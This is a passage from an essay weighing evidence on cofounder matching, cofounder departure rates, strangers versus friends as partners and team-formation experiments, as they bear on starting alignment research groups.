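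AI tools are a plausible cause of the recent increase, because one person can now produce software that used to require a team. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026), Nasdaq found that applications to start one-person businesses had risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while applications from businesses likely to hire staff had barely changed. Nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology and finance.

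However, the trend is older than today's AI tools. Walker and Shad found that it sped up in early 2025, but they also credit the example of successful solo founders and the wish to keep creative control. Not every application leads to a serious company, either. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, reports that solo business filings have doubled since 2019, while the number of full-time owners has stayed flat and plans to hire have fallen.

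Revenue among solo founders appears to be becoming more unequal. Carey found that the median solo company formed through Stripe Atlas earned 23 percent less in its first six months in 2025 than the median did a year earlier, while revenue at the top decile rose 19 percent. AI may be helping the best founders do more while encouraging many others to try businesses that earn very little. Solo companies whose products depend on AI earned almost twice as much over two years as other solo companies, but the difference may reflect demand for AI products and is weak evidence about whether AI can replace a cofounder.

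None of these records compares similar founders with and without AI tools, so they don't establish that the best number of founders has fallen. They may also be out of date. Carey's comparison at 24 months can include only companies that started by about mid-2024, and their founders spent much of that period without today's coding agents.

Under Lazear's model, AI reduces the need for a cofounder if it improves the skill that holds a founder back. A researcher whose main weakness is programming may no longer need an engineer as a partner. A coding agent will not help much if the weakness is deciding which results to trust or giving a struggling colleague honest feedback. As AI takes over more of the programming, matching programmes for research leads may have less reason to look for engineers and more to look for people with good research judgement or experience of supervising others.

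## Company records on strangers, friends and cofounder departures

Cofounders have to stay together long enough to use the skills an organiser looks for. Carta's ownership records show how often founders leave American start-ups that have raised money. They don't show how the founders met, so the evidence on strangers comes mainly from two research projects that at first seem to contradict each other.

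### How often cofounders leave

Walker (2026), in *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining*, analysed 18,920 American start-ups that began with two founders between 2016 and 2025. All had raised money from venture capital firms or angels (individuals investing their own money). Of the companies started in 2017, 25.6 percent had lost a cofounder by year four. Walker does not separate quarrels from dismissals or friendly exits, and many of the companies may have carried on without the person who left.

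If twenty alignment groups each relied on a pair of founders and lost founders at that rate, about five groups would be missing a founder after four years. A short doctorate also takes four years, so around fifteen pairs would still be intact when their members could have finished training to lead on their own.

Departures were most common among companies that started between 2020 and 2022. Walker suggests causes including inflated valuations, changes in interest rates, and investors who poured money into start-ups and then abruptly stopped. The rate looks slightly lower for companies that started later, but this may not last. A company that began in early 2024 was only about two years old when Walker published the analysis, so any later departures had not yet happened. It had also had less time to raise money, so the youngest companies in the data are those that raised it quickly, and they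 may have had stronger teams from the start.

A year earlier, cofounder departures seemed to be rising. *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common* (Walker, 2025) found that recent start-ups were more likely than older ones to lose a founder in their first three years. *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (Walker, 2025) found that nearly one in four founders of companies from late 2021 had left within three years. These results fit the later one better than their titles suggest, because the newest companies with a three-year record in 2025 dated from 2022 at the latest and so belonged to the group whose departure rate turned out to be the highest.

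The rates in the three analyses are harder to reconcile:

| Analysis | Sample | Team size | Money raised | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, April 2025 | 76,978 founders | Two or three | Any from venture capital or angels | 20.3% by year four, for 2017 |
| Walker, October 2025 | 22,352 founders | Two or three | At least one venture capital round | 17.1% after three years, for early 2017 |
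| Walker, March 2026 | 18,920 companies | Two | Any from venture capital or angels | 25.6% by year four, for 2017 |

The main difficulty is that a share of founders differs from a share of companies. Suppose ten pairs each start a company, and two of those companies lose one founder each. Then 20 percent of the companies have lost a founder, but only 10 percent of the founders (two of twenty) have left. The two percentages are equal only if both founders leave every affected company.

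If all the teams in the October analysis had been pairs, 17.1 percent of founders leaving would mean that between 17 and 34 percent of companies had lost someone, depending on how often both founders left. If each founder had a 17.1 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, 31 percent of pairs and 43 percent of trios would lose at least one member.

People who write about these figures often confuse the share of cofounders who leave with the share of teams that lose one. SaaStr's *The Brutal Math of Co-Founder Breakups* reports that about 23 percent of cofounders had left within three years, but describes this as nearly one in four founding teams. The share of teams would almost certainly be higher. Walker makes the opposite mistake in the 2026 analysis, concluding that about a quarter of founders leave before earning all their shares. If each affected pair lost one founder,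 only about an eighth of founders had left.

The April analysis is ambiguous because Walker counts the sample in founders but describes the 20.3 percent as a share of companies. If it is a share of companies, it is oddly low, because adding trios to the pairs should raise the proportion of companies that lose somebody. If it is a share of founders, then either many of the affected pairs had lost both founders or trios lost members unusually fast. Of the three figures, 25.6 percent is the best base rate for pairs, because it is clear what Walker counted.

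### Breakups that ownership records miss

All three analyses leave out companies that never raised money. Founders of those companies might leave sooner because nobody is paying them, or stay longer because no investor is pressing them to grow. Wasserman (2012), in *The Founder’s Dilemmas*, a talk at Stanford University, said that investors' boards often remove founders as chief executive. In his data, half the founders who began as chief executive had lost that position after a little more than four years, and the board had initiated 73 percent of the replacements. A replaced founder may stay at the company in another role, but investors probably decided some of the departures that Carta records. A small research group living on grants would face less of that pressure.

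Carta's records also miss teams that split before they incorporated, since those teams had no shares to record. This makes the records a poor benchmark for a matching programme, where most unsuitable pairs should split before incorporating. A programme that counts every pair from its first trial project would seem to have a much higher breakup rate than Carta's, even if its founders chose their partners more carefully.

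A dispute can also close the company before anyone formally leaves it, which is why Walker says the October data probably undercount cofounder disputes. The number of missing cases could be large. Wasserman cites an older study in which venture capitalists attributed 65 percent of the failures among their investments to problems with people, and about 35 percent to problems with the product, the market or the running of the business. Cofounder disputes must account for less than 65 percent, because the category also covers trouble with employees and others. Investors may also prefer blaming the founders to blaming their own judgement of the market.

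So among everyone who sets out to found a company with a partner, the breakup rate over four years is probably well above 25.6 percent. And because most people found companies with somebody they already know, the 25.6 percent figure mainly describes teams with prior ties. Teams of strangers could break up much more or much less often without noticeably changing it.

### Strangers on Kickstarter

Greenberg and Mollick, who found in *Sole Survivors* that solo ventures outlasted teams, have also studied teams that include strangers. Their paper *The "devil" you don't know*, in the *Journal of Business Venturing*, covers more than 3,000 companies that had raised money on Kickstarter. According to Gustafsson's *Unknown co-founders increase the risk of startup failure*, they compared teams that had at least one stranger among the founders with teams in which everyone already knew each other. A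 team could therefore count as having a stranger even if its other members were old friends.

The teams with a stranger began well, attracting almost 50 percent more backers on average. Gustafsson suggests that new contacts broadened their networks. Close friends tend to know many of the same people, so two strangers can reach more potential backers between them. A broader network would probably help a research group less, because the group needs a few large funders rather than hundreds of small ones. It might still help the group find people to hire.

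After the campaign, the teams with a stranger were less likely to deliver what they had promised their backers, and more likely to be inactive or closed when Greenberg and Mollick followed up. Gustafsson calls both differences significant, meaning that they are unlikely to be due to chance, though they may not be large. Many of the founders blamed delays and failures on difficulty working together.

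The extra backers might explain some of the missed deliveries. A team with 300 orders has more to make and post than a team with 200, and it may have attracted the extra orders by promising a more ambitious product. Such a team could fall behind even if its members got on well. The founders' answers are evidence that this isn't the full explanation, though people may find it easier to blame a partner they barely know than to blame a friend.

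Selection effects are another concern. Some founders turn to a stranger because their friends have already said no, perhaps for good reasons, such as doubts about the idea or difficulty working with the founder. These ventures would close more often no matter who joined them.

Greenberg and Mollick found no evidence that strangers brought more varied or deeper expertise than other cofounders did, which is perhaps the most important result for matching. The founders in this study who chose strangers seem to have had the difficulty of working with someone they didn't know without gaining a missing skill. They may have chosen people who were available and enthusiastic without assessing what the venture needed.

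This weakens the case for simply introducing strangers to each other, but it is less of a problem for an organiser who assesses their skills first. The Kickstarter data can't show whether that approach would work, because the teams in the study lacked the benefit that is supposed to justify the match.

The data are also fairly old. Greenberg (2020) lists *Strangers on a Founding Team*, a paper with Mollick that is probably an earlier version of the same paper, as already under revision. Somers dates the projects in the *Sole Survivors* survey to between 2009 and May 2015, and the comparison of strangers may draw on similar projects. Founders who met online then had fewer tools for working together remotely than they would now, though better tools might not do much to reduce mistrust.

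### Friends and former colleagues in technology companies

Wasserman's research is less favourable to friends. It draws on nearly 10,000 founders of American technology and life-science companies over 12 years, according to The Harvard Crimson. Wasserman tracked the share of each founding team that remained at the company as it aged.

At first, teams of friends were about as stable as other teams, but after this "honeymoon", as Wasserman calls it in *Founder's Dilemmas*, they lost founders significantly faster. Teams of family members were even less stable. Together, teams of friends and family were less stable than teams of acquaintances or "relative strangers". Teams of former coworkers were the most stable.

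The effect seems to grow with the number of friendships. OnStartups' *Avoiding Founder Failure 26 Quick Tips and Real Data*, a collection of figures from Wasserman's book, reports that each additional social tie within a team raises the likelihood of a cofounder leaving by about 30 percent. This is a relative increase, so if a team without friendships had a 20 percent chance of losing a founder, one friendship would raise it to 26 percent. Three mutual friends have three friendships among them, so their chance would be about 44 percent if the effects multiply, which is only an assumption.

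Wasserman attributes this to friends leaving too much unsaid. They assume that they trust each other and want the same things, so they don't check. They also have more to lose from an argument, because it could end the friendship as well as the company. Acquaintances are aware that they don't know each other well, which makes it easier to ask awkward questions early. Friends may also know little about how well the other person works, and if one of them can't keep up as the company grows, the other has to demote a friend.

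Wasserman illustrates this with the car-sharing company Zipcar, whose two founders met through their children's day-care centre. One of them, Robin Chase, had heard about a start-up that fell apart over the division of shares. To avoid that, she proposed an equal split at once, and the two shook hands on it. Chase later called it "the stupidest handshake I had ever made". After the agreement, she spent a year and a half building the company while her cofounder kept her day job and, in Wasserman's account, contributed much less.

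The three founders of Ockham Technologies, who had worked together before, took longer over the same decision. They agreed on a split of 50, 30 and 20 percent, then discussed what might make it unfair. Ken, the founder who had come up with the idea, had just become a father and wasn't sure he wanted to leave his job. So the agreement set out one division of shares if he joined full-time, another if he joined part-time, and terms for buying back his shares if he didn't join at all.

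Wasserman chose these two cases to illustrate a point, so they don't test it. Still, the Ockham founders' approach doesn't depend on having been colleagues. Two strangers who want to start a research group could have the same conversation about what happens if one of them gets an offer from an AI company six months later. Wasserman argues that this conversation also tests the pair, because if they can't get through it, they have learned that they are incompatible without losing much.

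The range of outcomes matters as well as stability. In *Founder's Dilemmas*, Wasserman describes teams of friends and family as having the widest range, from the most glorious to the most disastrous. If a field needs a few outstanding research groups more than many adequate ones, it might accept a higher rate of departures for a better chance of producing outstanding groups. Wasserman's turnover figures do not show whether teams of friends offer that better chance.

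The advantage of former coworkers is easier to believe because it also appears in research on survival. Honoré (2021), in *Your Startup Team*, studied the work histories of about 6,000 founding teams in technology manufacturing. Teams whose members had shared experience were more likely to survive than teams with disparate histories, and the teams that performed especially well had some of both. Former colleagues who have also worked elsewhere can trust each other and still bring different knowledge.

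Part of this advantage probably comes from selection, since someone who has had thirty colleagues can choose the one they would most want to start a company with. A matching programme tries to reproduce that selection in a few weeks. The results suggest that an organiser should ask applicants about their former colleagues before introducing them to anyone new. Many newcomers to alignment research have probably not worked in the field long enough to have suitable colleagues there, so they are the ones who would need to be matched with strangers.

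### Whether the two sets of findings conflict

Wasserman found that teams of strangers were more stable than teams of friends, while Greenberg and Mollick found that Kickstarter teams with a stranger did worse than teams whose members all knew each other. Both results could be correct, partly because the two projects compared strangers with different groups. Wasserman separated friends from former coworkers, but Greenberg and Mollick's teams of people who already knew each other could include both.

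An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose, for the moment, that both projects had measured the chance of losing a founder within four years:

| Relationship before founding | Chance of losing a founder |
|---|---|
| Former coworkers | 15% |
| Strangers | 25% |
| Friends or family | 30% |

If half of the teams with prior ties are former coworkers and half are friends or family, their average is 22.5 percent. Strangers then do better than friends but worse than teams with prior ties as a whole. Once friends and family make up more than two thirds of the teams with prior ties, strangers do better than those teams overall. Friends and family made up only a little over half in Wasserman's technology companies. Their share may well have been higher on Kickstarter, where many projects are small and artistic, so the difference in comparison groups might not be enough to reconcile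 the findings.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Wasserman counted founders who left, whereas Greenberg and Mollick looked at whether the venture delivered its product and stayed active. Zipcar would do badly on the first measure if an unhappy founder left, but well on the second because the company became well known. Conversely, two strangers who fall out may both abandon the project, with nothing to hold them to it. The venture would then have failed, but it might never appear in the data as a founder's departure.

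The type of venture may also matter. Kickstarter ventures are often side projects, which people can keep going just because they enjoy each other's company. A technology company with investors changes quickly, and one founder may eventually have to tell another that the job now requires more than they can do. Many Kickstarter projects may not last long enough or grow enough to get past the honeymoon period that Wasserman describes.

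Finally, "stranger" covers different relationships. Wasserman's "relative strangers" may have had friends in common or met several times at conferences, while a stranger on a Kickstarter team may have been entirely unknown to the others. The categories for people who do know each other are also imprecise. Zipcar's founders would count as having a social tie in Wasserman's data and as already knowing each other in Greenberg and Mollick's, yet neither had seen the other work.

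The most plausible reading of this evidence is that having worked together matters more than liking each other. Former coworkers do well on both departures and survival. Strangers have trouble coordinating from the start, while friends tend to have trouble later, when they must deal with something they have avoided. Testing this interpretation would require measuring both departures and survival for the same teams.

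The founders of an alignment research group usually work full-time and may need to manage a growing staff, like the founders of Wasserman's companies. They also have to deliver work they have promised to a funder, which is closer to what Greenberg and Mollick measured. Both results are therefore relevant, and an organiser should expect both strangers and friends to need help, though with different problems.

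### Strangers who have help from an organiser

Both projects' results describe strangers who found each other more or less unaided, not strangers whom an organiser had screened and then given trial projects. Some of the founders may have tested each other on their own, but neither comparison separates them from those who committed straight away.

Screening and trial projects could plausibly reduce the lack of new skills and the poor coordination that Greenberg and Mollick found. Wasserman's results also give some encouragement, because people without a friendship to protect may find it easier to end a bad trial.

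But a programme could also produce worse matches. Participants who must find a partner by a fixed date may settle for whoever is left, and they choose from a few dozen people rather than from everyone they might meet. Some applicants may also be people whose former colleagues did not want to found a company with them. This evidence therefore does not show whether screened strangers stay together longer than unaided ones, or nearly as long as former coworkers.

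## Experiments that assign people to teams

Selection effects could explain many of the patterns in company records. Researchers can largely avoid them by deciding at random who works with whom, or who gets to choose, because the groups should then be similar in ability and ambition on average.

Most of these experiments use students on business courses, because few people would let a researcher choose their cofounder. The results may not hold for people who would leave a job to start a research group.

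### Choosing teammates and choosing ideas

Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, studied 939 engineering students on a compulsory business course at Hamburg University of Technology. The students worked in 310 teams, nearly all of three people, and had 11 weeks to develop a business proposal. The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One group could choose only their teammates, one only their idea, one both, and one neither.

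Students who could choose teammates had about half an hour in a hallway to find them. A bell rang every two minutes to encourage them to talk to somebody new. Teams that could not choose an idea received a one-page description of a problem and a possible solution. At the end, each team submitted a pitch deck, a short set of slides presenting a business to investors. Forty entrepreneurs and investors judged the decks without seeing the students' names. They rated qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and divided an imaginary $1 million among the proposals they liked.

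The table compares each group's overall score with that of the teams that chose neither. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. The adjusted figures account for differences among judges, the mentors who taught the teams, and semesters.

| What the team could choose | Adjusted difference | Difference in raw averages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Teammates only | 0.20 | 0.05 |
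| Idea only | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A gain of 0.40 would move a typical team from the middle of the ranking to about the 66th percentile, and a gain of 0.20 to about the 58th. The benefit of choosing an idea is fairly well supported, but the benefit of choosing teammates is doubtful, because it is close to zero in the raw averages and not statistically significant at the usual threshold under the stricter of two methods. Teams that chose both did not do statistically significantly better than teams that chose neither.

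They also did significantly worse than teams that chose only their idea and whose members Boss and colleagues had put together at random. In the adjusted results, judges gave the random teams about $31,000 of the imaginary money each, compared with about $20,000 for the teams whose members had picked each other.

Choosing an idea may have helped partly because students picked ideas that suited their interests and skills. Boss and colleagues estimate that this better fit accounted for about 13 percent of the gain, and they suspect that much of the rest came from motivation, which their surveys could not measure well. The chosen ideas don't seem to have been better in themselves, since online raters gave 15 of them about the same scores as the 15 assigned ideas.

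When students could choose teammates, they tended to choose people they already knew and people of the same gender and field of study. Prior ties accounted for about 18 percent of the gain from choosing a team. Students who could choose only their teammates ended up in teams whose members overlapped more in the tasks they wanted to do. The habits that Ruef and colleagues found among American founders seem to appear even when people have many potential teammates to meet and a bell signals when to move on.

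Boss and colleagues think overconfidence explains why teams that chose both their members and their idea did not do best, even though each choice seemed to help on its own. These teams rated their chance of success nearly 14 percentage points higher than teams with no choice rated theirs, but the judges rated it only about 2 points higher. Three friends with their own idea may stop looking for its faults because they reassure each other and, unlike strangers, don't have to persuade each other that it is any good.

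This explanation is plausible but not well tested. Boss and colleagues measured confidence at the end of the course, so they can't show that confidence led to worse work. If the confident teams had become complacent, they might also have skipped classes, but attendance was about the same in all four groups. Lack of variety within teams did not explain the result either.

The teams that chose both were about 9 percentage points less likely to lose a member during the course, which Boss and colleagues link to members' satisfaction with working together. But these teams did not produce the best proposals. Judging a matching programme only by its breakup rate could therefore be misleading, especially if the programme lets friends pair up.

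Which teams gained also matters if the goal is to produce a few outstanding groups. Choosing teammates improved results only between about the 31st and 54th percentiles. Choosing an idea improved results between about the 26th and 89th percentiles, so it helped strong teams as well as weak ones.

These results give some support to residential cohorts in which strangers form teams and then decide what to work on. They are less encouraging for incubators that supply both the partner and the idea. But the comparison is partly unfair to incubators, because the Hamburg students received their partners and topics at random. Incubators assign them deliberately to improve the fit, according to *Choosing Team Members versus Ideas* (2016), the researchers' registered plan in the AEA RCT Registry. A careful organiser might do better than chance, though not necessarily better than the participants. Lazar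 and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Gong in which self-chosen teams outperformed both random teams and teams formed by a matching algorithm.

For alignment research, the safer lesson is to let a new pair choose its own question. Would-be research leads need practice choosing questions anyway, and being handed a finished agenda may make them less enthusiastic.

### Close classmates and strangers with different skills

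The Hamburg experiment varied how much choice people had, but not whether their skills were complementary. In *Forming Entrepreneurial Teams*, Lazar and colleagues tested whether teams do best when their members have both rapport and complementary skills. The paper contains two observational studies and one experiment.

The first study used 206 technology teams that raised money on Kickstarter in 2014 and described on their campaign pages how they had come together. Two assistants sorted the teams by these descriptions. Teams that mentioned only friendship, family or romance raised an average of $35,000, those that mentioned only professional or educational backgrounds raised $121,500, and those that mentioned both raised $232,000. After controls for factors such as the founders' experience and the type of product, teams with both still raised about $148,000 more than teams with only personal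 ties.

However, most teams did not explain how they had formed, and the teams that gave an explanation raised about twice as much as the others. Founders who wrote about their team may simply have been better at promotion. A page that describes a friendship and the members' qualifications may also be more persuasive than one that describes only the friendship, even if the teams are equally good.

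The second study followed 242 teams that applied to a technology start-up competition in Israel. Of the 23 teams that had formed both for skills and through personal ties, 16 got in, or 70 percent, compared with 23 percent of teams that had formed only for skills and 20 percent of those that had formed only through personal ties. Lazar and colleagues say the judges did not know which strategy a team had used. But the committee that selected the entrants read application forms in which the teams described how they had formed, so a good account of the team could have influenced the decision.

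Lazar and colleagues also surveyed 37 of the admitted teams about their transactive memory (knowing who knows and does what). On a scale from 1 to 7, teams that had formed for both personal ties and skills averaged 6.35, compared with 5.59 for teams with only personal ties and 5.31 for teams formed only for skills. Teams with higher scores were more likely to pass the semi-finals. Because there were so few teams, the analysis had no controls and used a looser standard of significance than usual, so it is better treated as a reason to run the experiment than as reliable evidence.

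The experiment took place in entrepreneurship courses at a large university in the eastern United States. It had 287 participants in 94 teams, about half undergraduates and half online MBA students with an average age of 33. Lazar and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

Students first pitched ideas and voted for the best ones. The researchers then built a team, usually of three, around each winner. Some winners got teammates they already knew and felt relatively close to, while others got strangers. Based on their CVs, teammates had either the same strongest skill or different ones. The skills were general management, marketing and sales, finance, and technical work. Neither the students nor their instructors knew how the teams were chosen.

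Every team then started a real business, selling things like customised 3D-printed products. The undergraduates ran theirs for seven weeks and the MBA students for two hours. The average profit was $784.

Lazar and colleagues report differences in profit but not the average for each group. The averages in the table are estimates, rounded to the nearest $50, calculated from those differences, the overall average and the likely number of teams in each group.

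| Teammates | Strongest skills | Profit compared with the first group | Approximate average profit | Transactive memory (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Same | – | $1,100 | 5.38 |
| Strangers | Different | $346 lower | $750 | 5.24 |
| Close | Same | $521 lower | $600 | 5.27 |
| Close | Different | $358 lower | $750 | 5.84 |

Teams of strangers with the same strongest skill earned the highest profits, although theory predicts they would earn the least. Profits varied so much from team to team that this could easily be chance. To be statistically significant, the gap between the two groups of strangers would have had to reach nearly $700, close to the average team's profit. So the experiment can't rule out that complementary skills raised profits considerably, or that they lowered them.

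The result for transactive memory is clearer. After three weeks, close teammates with different skills scored about 0.5 points higher than strangers with the same skill and about 0.6 points higher than every other group. Closeness and a mix of skills raised the score only when combined. This makes sense, because three marketers have little expertise to keep track of, and three specialists who have just met need time to learn what the others can do.

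Strangers with complementary skills scored lowest, but only slightly below the two groups with overlapping skills. They missed the extra benefit that close teammates got from having complementary skills. They still came to like each other. Members of stranger teams rated their liking for their teammates at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.87 in the close teams. An organiser who introduces strangers with different skills can therefore expect them to get along, but to need more than three weeks to work out who does what.

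The organiser could try to speed this up. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Mixing Business and Pleasure for Competitive Advantage*, two of the researchers suggest that teams can develop the same knowledge by talking openly about who is good at what. Two would-be research leads could spend an afternoon deciding who has the final word on experiments, hiring and the budget, then revisit those decisions a month later, when they know each other better. The experiment did not test whether such conversations work.

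It is also unclear whether better transactive memory earned the teams more money. Each extra point on the transactive memory scale was associated with about $365 more profit. From this, Lazar and colleagues estimate that closeness added $219 to the profits of teams with complementary skills by helping them coordinate. But among teams with complementary skills, the close teams earned about $12 less than the teams of strangers. If coordination did bring in an extra $219, something else about being close must have cost the teams roughly as much. Able or hard-working students might also coordinate well and sell more, which would produce the same link even if coordination didn't raise profits.

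For these reasons, the claim in INSEAD Knowledge that teams with both rapport and complementary skills "performed better in terms of sales" is too strong. Lazar and colleagues think the experiment may have been too small to detect a direct effect on profits, which is possible.

The random assignment also has a small flaw. In rare cases, winners who were due to get close teammates did not have enough close classmates, so the researchers gave them strangers instead. As a result, the stranger teams included a few more people with few friends in the class. "Close" meant only that a rating was above the median, so many of the classmates counted as close probably knew each other much less well than the friends in Wasserman's companies.

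### Differences in general ability

Two partners can have similar skills but solve problems at different speeds. *Ability Dispersion and Team Performance* (Hoogendoorn, Parker and van Praag, 2014) tested the effect of such differences in 49 teams of about 12, made up of 573 first-year students at a college in Amsterdam. Each team sold shares in a real company, ran it for an academic year and then closed it.

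Before the course, every student took a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. Hoogendoorn and colleagues then divided each class into quarters by score. In some classes they combined the top quarter with the bottom quarter, and the two middle quarters into a second group. In other classes they combined the top two quarters into one group and the bottom two into another. This produced some teams whose members had similar scores and others whose members had very different ones.

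Teams with a moderate spread of scores did best, making an average profit of €115, while teams with little spread lost €94 and those with a wide spread lost €37. Profits peaked when the standard deviation of a team's scores was about a quarter of its average score, slightly above the typical spread in the experiment. Sales followed a similar pattern, but that result depended on a few unusual teams.

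Hoogendoorn and colleagues explain this with a model in which people of similar ability gather in sub-teams, each of which takes on a different task. Some variety in ability spreads members over several tasks, so they don't all crowd into one where extra effort achieves little. With too much variety, too many people end up on tasks that contribute little to the company. The model fits the data, but the researchers did not observe whether sub-teams formed this way.

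Two founders can't divide themselves into sub-teams, so the best spread of ability for a team of 12 is weak evidence of the best spread for a pair. These results are not a good reason for a matching programme to pair a brilliant researcher with a mediocre one. The finding that people with similar test scores are not automatically the best partners may still apply to pairs.

A team's average test score had no statistically significant effect on its results. The best estimate was that each extra point raised profits by about €20, but the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of €31 to a gain of €70. Average scores ranged from 14 to 23, so the best estimate implies a difference of about €180 between the weakest and strongest teams, which is large compared with the average profit of €24. The experiment was too small to show whether ability matters, and organisers should still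 select for it.

Boss and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, run by Hoogendoorn and other coauthors, in which teams with a more even mix of men and women outperformed male-dominated ones. Founders who choose their own teammates usually form single-sex teams, so an organiser who introduces people more widely might also benefit from more mixed teams.

The Amsterdam students could not normally change teams, and only six did. But a team could dismiss a member if two thirds of the team voted for it and the professor agreed. Nearly 30 percent of teams dismissed someone at least once during the year, mainly for not doing their share. A dismissed student lost 12 of the year's 60 credits. Many teams dismissed someone despite this penalty, which suggests that uneven effort is a common problem among people who did not choose each other. Two strangers who start a research group could not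 settle such a dispute by majority vote.

### Whether people learn from the peers they are given

All these results concern what teams achieved together. None of the researchers assigned partners at random and later tested each person on work done alone, so the studies don't measure how much partners teach each other.

Some of the experiments came close to measuring individual ability. The registered plan for the Hamburg experiment listed changes in students' motivation and in their belief in their own abilities among its main outcomes. These outcomes describe individuals, but they are a poor substitute for ability, as the overconfident teams in that experiment illustrate. In Amsterdam, about half of each student's grade depended on individual performance, but professors graded that performance on work done within the team. A good partner could therefore have raised a student's grade without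 teaching the student anything lasting.

There is better evidence that people benefit from other teams nearby. Hasan and Koning (2019), in *Prior ties and the limits of peer effects on startup team performance*, ran an experiment at a start-up bootcamp. If a team's members did not already know others at the bootcamp, their prototype was two thirds of a standard deviation better when the neighbouring teams performed one standard deviation better. Teams whose members already knew many others there talked less to their neighbours and did not benefit from them.

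So people who arrive at a cohort without friends may get more out of it, because they have more reason to talk to the people at the next table. This is a different advantage from having a stranger as a cofounder. It suggests that organisers should plan seating as well as pairings, and perhaps seat groups of old friends apart.

But a team can build a better prototype without becoming more skilled, for example by borrowing a good idea from another team. *Field experiments in networks, innovation and entrepreneurship*, a dissertation on a three-week start-up bootcamp, found that teams with access to more ideas through their networks got better evaluations from their peers and more views of their crowdfunding pages. Borrowed ideas help with the current project, but a researcher who picks up a good experiment from a colleague is not necessarily any better at thinking of the next one.

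The nearest thing to evidence of teaching is an experiment on advice. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2018) arranged for the founders of 100 fast-growing technology firms in India to get advice in person from other founders. Some advisers managed people actively, with regular meetings, consistent goals and frequent feedback, while others were less involved. They report that firms whose founders had active advisers grew 28 percent larger and were 10 percentage points less likely to fail.

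Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps records of such trials, notes that founders with hands-on advisers were more likely to change how they managed. Their firms also lost fewer employees and survived at a higher rate eight months later. The advisers did not join the firms, so the improvement could not come simply from having a better manager on the team. The founders had apparently learned something useful from their peer advisers.

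This is encouraging for a researcher who needs to learn management. But the advice helped less if the adviser was not a good example, so two researchers who have never managed anybody would probably teach each other little about it. Innovation Growth Lab's *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* also reports that founders who already had an MBA or had been through an accelerator did not respond to the advice at all. Most alignment researchers have neither background, so they may have more to gain.

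The result also weakens the case for matching, because if founders can improve their management by talking to an experienced peer, they may not need that peer as a cofounder. An organisation that wants more research leads could introduce promising researchers to good managers for regular advice, which would be much easier than persuading each manager to leave a job and start something new. Research judgement may be harder to pass on in conversation, and this experiment provides no evidence about that.

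### Introductions between scientists

Scientists are closer than business students to the people an alignment programme would match. In *A field experiment on search costs and the formation of scientific collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested whether a short meeting could lead to joint research at Harvard Medical School. The school and its affiliated hospitals and institutes employ 11,000 faculty, according to a World Bank blog post, so even colleagues with common interests could easily never have met.

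Boudreau and colleagues took researchers who were interested in applying for a grant and randomly assigned them to 90-minute sessions, where they shared information about their work in a structured way. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, being in the same session raised the chance that two people would apply together from 0.16 percent to 0.28 percent, an increase of 75 percent.

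The chance for any one pair remained tiny, but a session contains many pairs. If 30 people attend, there are 435 pairs, and an increase of 0.12 percentage points would produce about one extra joint application for every two sessions. Two sessions would take 90 hours of the participants' time in total, which seems reasonable for a new collaboration if it turns out to be a good one.

The experiment shows that scientists miss collaborators they would be willing to work with, even when those people work nearby and can apply for the same money. This is direct evidence for one of the assumptions behind cofounder matching. Alignment researchers are spread over more cities and institutions, so they might miss even more potential collaborators. But their field is much smaller than Harvard's medical faculty, and many of them may already know of each other through conferences and online forums.

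The sessions had a larger effect on pairs from the same specialisation. An earlier version of the study, *Collocation and Scientific Collaboration*, also found a larger effect on people who had written papers together and on pairs that included a woman. Some of the new applications therefore came from former coauthors who had been reminded of each other. General introductions seem to favour people who are already alike, so an organiser who wants to connect researchers with managers would have to bring them together on purpose.

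Applying jointly for a grant is also a much smaller commitment than founding an organisation. The applicants kept their jobs and could part without awkwardness if they didn't get the grant. Counting applications does not show whether the joint research was better than what the two scientists would have done separately. If each gave up another good project for the joint one, the field may have gained little.

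### How student teams differ from founding teams

Another problem with the team experiments is that students mostly had to stay with the partners they were assigned, whereas a matching programme introduces people so that they can reject each other. Random assignment therefore measures the average effect of being paired with a stranger, including strangers a founder would have dropped after a fortnight.

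In the earlier invented example, pairs that founded after passing one trial project could expect a small gain, but if every pair had to found together, they would lose 2.8 on average. Researchers who ran an experiment without the option to leave would conclude that strangers make bad cofounders, even though a programme that tested the same strangers first would do some good.

Short experiments might also make close teammates look better, compared with strangers, than they would over several years. A course of seven or 11 weeks ends well within the honeymoon period that Wasserman found in teams of friends. Strangers spend much of such a course getting to know each other and have little time left to benefit from knowing each other better.

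The low stakes probably bias it the other way. Nobody on these courses had given up a salary, and a student who found a teammate difficult could put up with it until the end of term. Nor did anyone have to decide what to do when the money ran out or a partner got a better offer. In those situations, friends might forgive each other more and strangers might be quicker to leave.

The students also had less to offer each other than experienced adults would. A 21-year-old whose strongest skill is finance may have taken only two courses in it, so a team of students with complementary skills gains less than a team that pairs a good researcher with someone who has managed engineers for ten years. The MBA students in the American experiment had higher transactive memory scores than the undergraduates, and Lazar and colleagues suggest this was because the MBA students' expertise was easier to identify.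 Experiments on students may therefore underestimate the value of complementary skills among mid-career people.

A matching programme could run a more relevant experiment without forcing anyone to found a company with a stranger. It could assign partners at random for the first round of trial projects, then let participants choose whom to work with. Later, each participant could write a research proposal alone, and experts could judge the proposals without knowing who had worked with whom. This would test whether a few weeks beside a strong partner improves a person's own judgement. The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Detecting an effect as large as that of choosing an idea in the Hamburg experiment would take roughly 100 people in each group, or about seven cohorts for a programme that admits 30 at a time.

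## What matching programmes report about the teams they form

Unlike the students in most of these experiments, people on a matching programme can leave a partner who doesn't suit them. The organisers publish encouraging numbers, but these figures measure very different things, from accepted invitations to companies still open years later.

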